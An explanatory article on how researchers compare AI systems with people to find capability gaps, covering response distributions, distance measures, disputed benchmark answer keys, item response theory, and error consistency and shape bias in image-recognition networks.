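# Finding gaps in AI understanding by comparing AI systems with people

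## What it means to compare an AI system with people

Researchers can study what an AI system understands by giving the system and a group of people the same task and comparing their answers. Any task that both can attempt will work, such as naming the object in a photograph, finding the rule behind a puzzle, choosing between two gambles, or judging whether someone in a story acted wrongly. Where the answers differ, researchers may have found a capability gap, a specific ability that people show on the task and the system lacks. But answers often differ for other reasons. The system may just have a different style, or the people may have seen a picture for a fraction of a second while the system received the whole file.

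Comparisons between an AI system and people usually use response distributions. A response distribution is the share of answers to one question that falls on each option. If 60 of 100 people answer yes and 40 answer no, their distribution is 60% yes and 40% no. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also has a response distribution. It normally picks its words partly by chance, so its answers may differ if it is asked the same question 100 times.

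An AI system can score as well as people without resembling them. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) use "human-level" for accuracy that equals or beats people's. They use "human-like" for a similar pattern of judgements, including similar mistakes, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of opinion across a population. A program that does mathematics by methods no person uses can be human-level without being human-like. Some tasks don't require a system to be human-like. They note that copying people's mistakes may even do harm when the task is proving theorems or predicting the shapes of proteins.

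### Why a score is not enough

Two students who each get 80 of 100 questions right may have missed the same 20 questions or entirely different ones. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that there is one way to be right about a picture and many ways to be wrong. The score doesn't record what the wrong answers were, so mistaking a cat for a fox lowers it by the same amount as mistaking the cat for a teapot.

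An AI system can also score highly by using a method nobody had in mind. For *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues made drawings in which the main outline was either closed or open, with distracting lines scattered around it. People picked out the closed shape 88 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network trained on such drawings, got 99.95 percent right. The researchers then altered the drawings in 15 ways without retraining the network. Its accuracy held up with extra segments and with curvy outlines, as long as they weren't too large, but fell almost to chance when the lines changed in thickness or colour, neither of which affects whether a shape is closed. People who saw white lines instead of black ones scored about 90 percent.

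Inferring a similar method from similar answers is riskier than inferring a different method from different answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which work differently but always return the same sorted list. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use a similar strategy. If a model and a person fail on different items, that is strong evidence against a shared method. The paper builds on this idea with a score called error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same items right and wrong more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

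Ying and colleagues use a framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. Sorting a list is a problem, Quicksort is a procedure for solving it, and a silicon chip or a clerk with index cards can carry it out. Comparing answers gives evidence mainly about the problem being solved, meaning which inputs lead to which outputs. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like output without genuine thinking. Comparing answers can't settle that dispute, but it can show where a system's outputs differ from people's.

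### From Turing's game to language models

The idea of judging a machine by whether anyone can tell its behaviour from a person's goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The baseline for the machine was therefore how well a person does at the same deception, and a person doesn't always succeed.

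Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the version of the test that most people now know. A judge chats with a person and a program at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then says which one is human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person fluent in internet slang, and in 36 percent when it had only minimal instructions. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent. Judges would choose a perfect imitation 50 percent of the time, so even the 73 percent result shows that GPT-4.5 behaved differently from people.

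The test is poorly suited to finding specific gaps because each game yields only one overall verdict. The judges also didn't look very hard for missing abilities. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent. The reason they gave most often for a verdict was the witness's writing style.

In 1964 the psychologist David Green, who studied hearing, argued for what he called "molecular psychophysics", in which a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each single stimulus and not only the average over many. Geirhos and colleagues, who took their method from this idea, credit Green with foreseeing that accuracy would stop being a good test once models became good enough. Cognitive scientists apply a similar standard to computational models of cognition, which are programs meant to reproduce how people arrive at a judgement, so a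 program that avoids people's errors is a worse model of people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their paper on human-like intelligence, give the example of a model of physical intuition that Battaglia and colleagues published in 2013, which was also supposed to account for the ways people misjudge some physical scenes.

Language models learn from vast amounts of text that people wrote, and they will answer almost any question from a psychology laboratory. Researchers therefore now test them in much the same way as people, although nobody designed them as theories of the mind. The model's stage of training matters because the goal changes between stages. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it does well when it predicts what people would write, including their mistakes. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.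 Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and then adjust it towards the answers that raters prefer. They may also train it to work through problems step by step to a correct result. The goal for an assistant is to be right and useful rather than to predict what people would write.

### Two meanings of alignment

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) use "behavioural alignment" to mean how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's. In a footnote, they call this distinct from but related to the sense common in safety research, where alignment means that a model complies with human preferences and values. Here, behavioural alignment means how closely a model's responses match those people give on the same task, including their errors and disagreements. Value alignment means how far an AI system acts according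 to human values and intentions.

An AI system can easily behave like people without doing what they want, or the reverse. A model that reproduced a population's racial prejudices would match its behaviour closely, but few people would want that model making decisions about them. An assistant that solves a problem most people get wrong has low behavioural alignment on that problem but does what its user hoped for. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people, so a better imitation gives more reason to worry about how someone might use the model.

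The literature uses the word "aligned" in more than one sense. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) applies it to any model that has been through post-training, whatever values the model ended up with. Binz and colleagues found that post-training lowers behavioural alignment, so models that are "aligned" in the first sense are less aligned with human behaviour. Alignment is also distinct from ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) classes alignment with human values as a propensity, something a system tends to do, and treats propensities separately from what the system can do. A system may be able to give the answer people give and still tend to give another.

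### Measuring how far apart two sets of answers are

Suppose people split 60/40 on a question with two options. Model A always gives the majority answer. Model B gives it 60 percent of the time and the minority answer 40 percent of the time. Both models agree with people if we compare only the most common answers.

Total variation distance separates them. For each option, take the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers, ignore the sign, add the differences up and halve the sum:

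TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Here P(i) is the share of people who chose option i and Q(i) is the model's share. The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the distributions identical. It is ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4 for model A and 0 for model B.

Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is computed from individual answers. If a model gave probability q to the answer a person chose, the loss is −ln q, which is small when q is near 1 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. A model that puts probability 1 on the majority answer has an infinite average log loss, because it gave probability 0 to the answers that the other 40 percent of people chose. If model A instead put 0.99 on the majority answer, its expected log loss would be 0.6 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.01), or about 1.85, nearly all of it from the minority.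 Model B's expected log loss is about 0.67.

| Model | Probability on the majority answer | Total variation distance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with no doubt at all | 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite |
| A, with a trace of doubt | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

Model B matches people exactly, but its log loss is still 0.67. No model could score lower on this question, because people's answers are that unpredictable. A log loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much people disagree. The excess over this minimum, 1.18 for model A, is itself a measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

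The coin toss contains no information about people, yet it beats model A on both measures. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) score models against a similar baseline. They asked 45 language models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A perfect match scored 100, and a prediction no better than an even spread over the options scored 0. The best model scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

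Neither measure accounts for the order of the options, which matters on a rating scale. Suppose everyone rates an action 4 out of 5, while one model always answers 5 and another always answers 1. The total variation distance is 1 for both models, although 5 is closer to people's rating. Wasserstein distance also counts how far a model's answers must move to match people's. It multiplies each share of answers moved by the distance it moves, and takes the smallest possible total. This is 1 for the model that answers 5 and 3 for the model that answers 1. With only two options one step apart, as in the 60/40 question, Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance.

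A model can match the overall distribution of people's answers and still differ from each person. In 2015, people disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph, and most were quite sure of what they saw. A model that switched between the two descriptions from run to run could reproduce the overall split without resembling any individual viewer. Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to also check whether a model's answers are consistent across questions, as one person's tend to be.

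A model's distance from people is usually judged against human-human agreement, which is how well people match one another on the same task. Chance alone keeps people from matching perfectly. If two groups of 100 people are drawn from a population that splits 60/40, the distance between the groups will average about 0.06. With groups of ten, it will average about 0.17. A model that is 0.17 away from a group of ten people is therefore no further from them than another ten people would be on average.

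The human baseline also depends on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer 960 questions about images under four viewing conditions. On a typical item, 75 percent of people gave the most common answer when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, compared with 86 percent when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked.

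### From a difference to a capability gap

Showing that a difference in answers reflects a capability gap takes seven steps, and each one can go wrong. Researchers choose a task, collect human answers, match the conditions, collect the model's answers, compare the difference with how much people agree with each other, change one feature to isolate the cause, and test again.

The task must depend on the ability being tested and on little else. Burnell and colleagues also want items that have never been public, because a system that met a question during training may be recalling the answer. This risk is especially high for famous psychological tests. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, children say where a girl will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. Ying and colleagues think the standard items are probably in the web text that language models learn from. Badly worded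 questions are also a problem. People may disagree about a blurred object because the picture is ambiguous or because the question can be read two ways, and only disagreement about the picture is evidence about perception.

Researchers leave out human answers more often than any other part of a comparison. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found that 52 had no human baseline, while another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* warns against exaggerating human abilities by assuming that people would find a task easy, a habit it calls "anthropofabulation". Its example is bending a wire into a hook, which looks simple until someone tests whether people do it unprompted. Even careful studies can omit human data. Funke and colleagues expected people to cope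 with all 15 variants of the closed-shape drawings, but among the altered drawings they report human scores only for those with white lines. The choice of participants also matters. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* asks for an adequate sample of people who are new to the task, and Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.

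Testing people and models under different conditions can reverse the result of a comparison. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, people were right 67 percent of the time after glimpsing an image and 81 percent of the time when they knew the question and could take their time. Of the 20 models tested on the same items, 13 beat the people who had only glimpsed the images, but only 6 beat the people who could take their time. Whether the models outperformed people therefore depended on how the people were tested, which almost none of the 101 reports mention. Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, answer format and tools on both sides. Exactly equal conditions may be impossible, which is one reason to distinguish performance (what a test-taker scores) from competence (the underlying ability).

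The choice of items is also a condition of the comparison. An earlier experiment cropped and blurred photographs down to the smallest pieces that people could still recognise. Trimming these pieces slightly further cut human recognition by 71 percentage points but that of computer vision systems by only 14, and the researchers concluded that the machines lacked features critical for recognition. But the pieces had been chosen to be at the limit of human recognition. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable pieces, trimming them cut its recognition by 99 points, which showed that the supposed gap had come from how the pieces were selected.

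A model's answers depend on how researchers ask for them. The persona instructions in the Turing test doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without any change to the model. Hu and colleagues read a base model's distribution from the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, but they asked post-trained models to state a percentage for each option because that gave better predictions for those models. A single run is not enough, because answers to the same complex task can vary widely between repetitions. Even a hundred runs of one model are perhaps more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) measured agreement both among repeated answers from one model and among single answers from ten models of different families.

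The next step is the comparison with human-human agreement, which small samples can make unreliable. Kang and colleagues had a median of six online responses per image and condition, which is plenty for averages over 960 items but few for judging a single image. With too few people, a harmless difference can look like a failing. The opposite mistake can happen when confusing instructions make people agree poorly, because almost any model will then seem to match them well enough.

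If a difference remains after all this, researchers can look for its cause by changing a single feature and seeing whether the difference changes too. Funke and colleagues suspected that their network had never learned to follow an outline all the way round. They trained a restricted network that could use only small patches of the drawing, 33 pixels on a side, and it still got close to 90 percent right. It treated a line end next to a short edge as a sign of an open outline, which worked because the stray lines in the training drawings had only long edges. To see whether the original network used the same shortcut, the researchers tested both networks on drawings whose stray lines had shorter segments. The restricted network failed and the original one did well, so the original network didn't depend heavily on that shortcut. What it did use remained unknown.

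Repeating a test with new items and other systems helps avoid mistaking one model's limits for limits of AI in general. In 2018 Kim, Ricci and Serre reported that neural networks had difficulty learning to tell whether two shapes in an image were the same or different. They suggested that this kind of reasoning probably requires feedback connections like those in the brain. Their networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues tested ResNet-50, which is much deeper and also has no feedback connections. It reached high accuracy on all the same-different problems after training on 28,000 images, compared with a million in the earlier study. When they reduced the training set to 1,000 images, the same-different problems were again harder for the network than problems about spatial arrangement. They did not interpret this as a difference between networks and people, because people come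 to the experiment with a lifetime of visual experience.

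## When people disagree with a benchmark's answers

Developers usually score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Arithmetic answers can be calculated, but the key for a question about irony or good manners is often just the judgement of whoever wrote the question, or the majority vote of a few labellers. A model can therefore lose marks for giving the answer that most other people would give.

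### Checking the answer key against people

Ying and colleagues measured how often people agree with benchmarks' answers. They drew 30 questions at random from each of ten benchmark tasks and recruited 240 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person answered the 30 questions from one task, so about 24 people answered each question. None of the questions needed specialist knowledge. Participants judged, for example, whether a remark was ironic or what a character in a short story would do next. They answered using sliders that ran from 1 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings into choices. On a yes-or-no question, a rating of 50 or more counted as yes. Where each option had its own slider, the highest-rated option counted as the person's choice.

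On average, 63.5 percent of participants agreed with the official answer. On 80 of the 300 questions (26.7 percent), fewer than half agreed.

| Task | Agreement expected from guessing (%) | Agreement with the key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 44 | 90 |
| What a story character will believe or do | 50 | 79 |
| Dark humour | 50 | 70 |
| Everyday social situations | 33 | 69 |
| Irony | 50 | 68 |
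| Moral permissibility | 50 | 66 |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 50 | 63 |
| Same or different speaker in a film | 50 | 58 |
| Ambiguous social stories | 25 | 40 |
| Supportive or unsupportive comments | 33 | 32 |

The figure of 80 questions is probably a little too high. If 60 percent of the population agreed with an answer, about 11 percent of 24-person samples would still show less than half agreeing. The cut-off on the slider also turns ratings of 49 and 51 into opposite answers. But chance can't explain the last row of the table, where agreement over 30 questions was no better than guessing.

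One comment from that last task reads, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key lists it as unsupportive, but most participants, who saw it without the online conversation it came from, rated it as more supportive than not. The comment would encourage someone who had just defended the quotations but contradict someone who wanted them removed. Both answers are reasonable, but a model that chooses "supportive" is marked wrong.

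Other questions are faulty. In one story, Xiao Guang stops an angry friend from confronting a noisy neighbour, then waves at the friend. The question asks why he waves, but all four options explain why he laughs. Most participants disagreed with all four. They could express this only because each option had its own slider.

### What a high score means

Suppose three models take these 300 questions. The first answers like a participant picked at random, so it scores about 63.5 percent. The second always gives the most common human answer. It scores about 73 percent or a little more, because it is marked wrong on most of the 80 questions where most participants disagreed with the key. The third always matches the key, so it scores 100 percent but contradicts most participants on those 80 questions.

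The third model may have better judgement than people, or it may just be good at guessing what the benchmark's writers think, and we can't tell which from its score. A claim that a model has reached human level on such a benchmark therefore depends on how well people score against the same answer key, and on whether the key should be followed where people disagree with it.

### When most people are wrong

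Some questions have a correct answer regardless of what most people say. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from an online mathematics platform. A student was asked how many batches of spice mix can be made with 9 cups of chilli powder if each batch needs ¾ of a cup, and answered 27. The correct answer is 12, even if the whole class answers 27. Ying and colleagues accept that people make systematic errors. They recommend that benchmark creators publish the human responses and, where possible, an answer free of human bias, so that researchers can use whichever suits their purpose.

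It can be fair to keep the key's answer over the majority's when something other than opinion settles the matter, such as a calculation, a measurement or the facts given in the question. This rule can be hard to apply. In another of the stories, a fisherman called Kofi has repaired his net and believes it is in good condition. Monkeys tear it while he is away, and he doesn't see them do it. The question is whether he will buy repair equipment or go fishing. The key's answer is that he will go fishing, since he doesn't know about the damage. But the ratings formed two clusters, and Ying and colleagues think people interpreted the story differently. A reader who assumes that Kofi looks at his net before setting off could sensibly choose the repair equipment.

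Adding the missing information can show why people disagree. Ying and colleagues recommend giving people versions of a task with more or less context and comparing their judgements. If the story stated that Kofi sets off without looking at the net, anyone who still chose the repair equipment would be making a real mistake about what he knows. For the comment about the quotations, researchers could show people the whole conversation. If their ratings then converged, the original question had left out something essential. If the ratings still varied widely, people would seem to differ over what counts as supportive, and a single official answer would be hard to defend.

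Researchers can also ask experts. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from a crowd with three experts' estimates of how likely objects in photographs were to belong to a given class. The experts' ratings averaged roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for clear cases and 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones, so they were unsure about the ambiguous objects too. If they had been confident of one answer, the crowd's doubt would have looked more like error. Expert opinion carries less weight on whether a joke is funny, or on moral questions where informed people still disagree.

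### Keeping the disagreement in the data

For a long time, researchers mostly treated disagreement between labellers as noise. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) traces one line of work back to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated a single hidden correct label and the reliability of each labeller. Later researchers argued that disagreement may reflect ambiguity or several plausible interpretations. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H, a collection of images with the full distribution of labels people gave each one. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further, arguing that where the uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of answers is itself the correct answer.

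Ying and colleagues want benchmarks to use such distributions for perception, planning and reasoning as well as for questions of value. They recommend collecting similar numbers of answers from people and from the model, then comparing the two sets with a distance measure such as those described earlier. If people's answers form separate clusters, researchers should check whether the model reproduces them. A majority vote discards this information and can remove a smaller group's view from the data.

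Ying and colleagues also recommend recording how sure each person is. In their study, 57.7 percent of ratings fell between 20 and 80, so participants often had a leaning rather than a firm view. If 100 people all rate an answer at 60, their average is about the same as that of a group in which 60 people are certain the answer is right and 40 are certain it is wrong. But if both groups had to choose yes or no, the first would be unanimous and the second would split 60/40. A common objection is that people are bad at stating their own uncertainty. Ying and colleagues reply that cognitive scientists have studied such judgements for decades, and that a model of human thinking should account for this weakness too.

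Language models can't yet replace human labellers here. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites Kulmizev and colleagues, who found that the spread of labels from models only partly matches human disagreement and differs from one model to another.

### Comparing which questions are hard

Educational testing offers another way to look behind a total score. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, compare which questions are hard for people with which are hard for models. They use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that person i answers question j correctly as

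P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the person's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When the two are equal, the person has a 50 percent chance. The chance is 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 27 percent when it is one unit below.

Multiple-choice tests often need a fuller version, because a person with no idea of the answer can still guess it. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, use a model with three numbers for each question:

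P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The guessing parameter c is the chance that someone far too weak for the question still gets it right, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When a is 1 and c is 0.25, a person whose ability is one unit below the question's difficulty has a 45 percent chance of answering correctly, compared with 27 percent when c is 0.

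Psychometric alignment is a form of behavioural alignment. To measure it, He-Yueya and colleagues estimate each question's difficulty separately for people and for a set of model responses, then correlate the two lists. A correlation of 1 means the difficulties rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people and 100 runs of a model take a four-question test. For simplicity, we assume that every test-taker has an ability of 0, so the Rasch difficulty follows directly from the share of correct answers.

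| Question | People correct | Difficulty for people | Model runs correct | Difficulty for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −1.39 | 20% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 60% | −0.41 | 40% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.41 | 60% | −0.41 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.39 | 80% | −1.39 |

Both groups average two correct answers out of four, so comparing their scores would show no difference. But the correlation between how hard the questions are for people and how hard they are for the model is −1, because the questions people find easiest are the hardest for the model.

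He-Yueya and colleagues showed the same problem with real data. They took the answers of 150 pupils, mostly aged 11 or 12, to 50 mathematics questions and shuffled each pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every pupil kept the same total score, but the correlation between the questions' difficulties before and after shuffling was only 0.07. The correlation averaged 0.93 between separate samples of 150 real pupils.

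### How well the difficulties match

The models of 2024 fell far short of that human level. When He-Yueya and colleagues asked models to play particular pupils and consider whether those pupils could solve each problem, the correlation reached 0.58 for Meta's small Llama-8b and for GPT-3.5, but only 0.20 for the more capable GPT-4. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) reported a better result in college algebra, with a correlation above 0.8 between difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers and those estimated from students' answers. But no single model had as wide a range of ability as the students.

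More capable models didn't solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 models, including GPT-5, as a class of students. The correlation between how hard questions were for the models and how hard they were for real test-takers ranged from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70 percent were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Telling a model to answer like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

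These low correlations are not evidence that the models lack medical or mathematical ability, because when nearly every model answers a question correctly, there are hardly any errors from which to estimate its difficulty. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case. It compared models that accept images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, and GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right, so no correlation could be calculated for them.

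Elsewhere in that study, the differences do point to possible capability gaps. The correlations within each task were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, children struggled most with multiplication and fractions, while the models struggled most with counting objects in a picture. All the models performed close to chance at mental rotation, where they had to choose the rotated copy of a shape over its mirror image. Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks can do this well, so the weakness is not common to all AI systems.

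Better instructions can remove much of the mismatch. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 15-question test of subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had taken. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 536 times to predict a typical pupil's answers, it produced only five answer patterns, compared with 267 from the real pupils, and 64 percent of its attempts were entirely correct. They then described a pupil to the model by listing which of five skills the pupil had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, this raised the rank correlation with human difficulty from 0.24 to 0.86. Matching the mix of skills to that of the real pupils raised it to 0.90.

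The low starting figure was therefore largely due to the instructions. The model could work out which questions a pupil would miss once it was told which skill the pupil lacked. But the researchers had supplied the list of skills, and identifying those skills is a substantial part of understanding why pupils fail. They also used only one short test, whose data have been public for years.

### Choosing the same wrong answers

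Two groups can find a question equally hard and still make different mistakes on it. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared the wrong answers that models and students chose on 3,202 four-option questions. When a model answered wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59 percent of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the three wrong options would match it 33 percent of the time. The probabilities that models gave to the wrong options correlated only moderately with students' choices, at about 0.28 to 0.37 with the better of two methods.

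The score for similar mistakes divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most common wrong answer. If students' wrong answers split 30, 20 and 15 percent, a model that picks the second most common scores 20/30, or 0.67. The models averaged 0.73 to 0.80, but picking at random among the wrong answers in this example would already average 0.72. Comparisons between models also need care because each is scored only on the questions it got wrong, which numbered 1,781 for the smallest model and 435 for the largest.

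Worden and colleagues asked models to predict students' mistakes directly. The best of four openly available models identified the most common wrong option 47.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for guessing. Predicting individual students was harder. Given a student's earlier work, Llama-3.3-70B was right 85 percent of the time about students who went on to succeed, but only 13 percent of the time about those who went on to fail, because it nearly always predicted success. A tutor with this weakness would often miss the students who most need help. When a student's answer was wrong, the four models predicted the exact answer 4 to 14 percent of the time.

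Training may reduce this problem. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) trained models on artificial examples that paired misconceptions with the wrong answers they lead to. The models became better at writing plausible wrong options for tests, even though the training data included no real student errors.

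## Recognising objects in distorted pictures

Tests of object recognition avoid most arguments over the correct answers, because a photograph of a bear shows a bear whatever people say about it. But people and current AI systems both recognise nearly everything in clear photographs, which leaves few mistakes to compare. Researchers therefore distort the pictures until both start to fail, then check whether they fail on the same ones.

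### The model-vs-human experiment

Much of this research uses one collection of human answers, known as model-vs-human. It comes from *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), for which 90 people completed a total of 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of random noise. The participant then clicked on one of 16 classes of object, such as bear, bicycle, chair or knife, and guessed if unsure.

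The patch of noise, called a mask, cuts short the feedback that later stages of the visual system normally send to earlier ones after a picture disappears. Most image-recognition networks have no such feedback, so the researchers wanted to compare them with people's first impressions. They note that people might do better with more time.

The experiment used 17 sets of pictures. In 12 of them, the researchers altered photographs in a single way, such as blurring, rotating, lowering the contrast or adding noise, in most cases at several strengths. The other five contained sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Several people saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare answers picture by picture. The researchers also gave the pictures to 52 networks. Most had learned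 the 1,000 finer categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the researchers translated an answer such as "tabby cat" into "cat".

By 2021 the best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets. More training pictures helped more than cleverer designs did. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall. But the networks still made mistakes on different pictures from the ones people got wrong.

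### Measuring whether two observers fail together

To calculate error consistency, researchers count two observers as agreeing on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong, even if they choose different wrong classes. The score, k, compares this agreement with the amount expected by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each recognise 80 of 100 pictures, as follows:

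| | Second observer right | Second observer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First observer right | 72 | 8 |
| First observer wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 72 + 12 = 84 of the 100 pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so we would expect them to agree on 68 percent. The score is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

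*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives k a simple interpretation. If the second observer copied the first's results on some pictures and answered the rest independently, and the two were equally accurate, k would be the share of pictures copied. In the example, the observers would agree on all 50 copied results and, by chance, on 68 percent of the other 50, which is 34. That gives the 84 agreements in the table. Real observers don't copy each other, but copying half the results is easier to picture than a score of 0.5.

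This interpretation needs adjusting when one observer is more accurate than the other, because the highest possible score is then below 1. Suppose a person recognises 80 of 100 pictures and a model recognises 95. Even if the person also missed all five pictures the model missed, the two agree on only 85, and they would agree on 77 by chance. The highest possible score is therefore (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or about 0.35. If the model gets every picture right, the score is 0 however the person does. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. Two observers who are each 80 percent accurate and never miss the same picture score −0.25, not −1.

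Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures hard enough that people get about half of them right. In that case k equals the copied share however accurate the model is, although a very accurate model can't have copied much.

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 to measure how far two observers get the same pictures wrong. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for measuring agreement between two raters. On the pictures that mixed one object's shape with another's surface, pairs of people scored 0.33 on average. ResNet-50 scored only 0.07 with people, and so did CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain. Its developers had called CORnet-S the best current model of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. It scored 0.71 with ResNet-50, so its brain-inspired design had made almost no difference to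 which pictures it got wrong.

### Shape and texture

One reason for the different mistakes was already known. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had made 1,280 pictures in which shape and surface conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed each picture for 300 milliseconds and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. From the responses they calculated

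shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People's shape bias was 95.9 percent, so they nearly always called the elephant-skinned cat a cat. ResNet-50's was 22.1 percent. Three other networks scored between 17 and 43 percent.

Shape bias measures a preference, and a network that prefers texture may still be able to use shape well. Silhouettes test that ability more directly because they have no texture. In the 2020 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognised 75 percent of silhouettes, while the networks recognised only 54 percent on average. So the networks with ordinary training preferred texture and were also worse than people at recognising objects by shape.

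That gap was not built into this type of network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A new ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 percent. The network trained on ordinary photographs hadn't needed to learn shape, because small patches were often enough to identify the object. A network restricted to patches 9 pixels wide had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70 percent of the time. A network of the same design, trained and tested on repainted pictures, did so 10 percent of the time.

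Training pictures may also explain why networks make such similar mistakes. In their 2021 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but also learned from ImageNet. The two networks' error consistency on sketches was 0.74. The score was 0.44 between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts. The pattern was weaker for silhouettes, where the two scores were 0.71 and 0.67.

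A high shape bias does not guarantee human-like vision. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained to withstand tiny alterations designed to fool them. Networks with more of this training had a higher shape bias but coped worse with ordinary distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50 percent.

The measure excludes every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model that gave nine shape answers, one texture answer and answers that matched neither for the other 1,270 pictures would score 90 percent. The pictures also don't separate shape from texture cleanly. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from.

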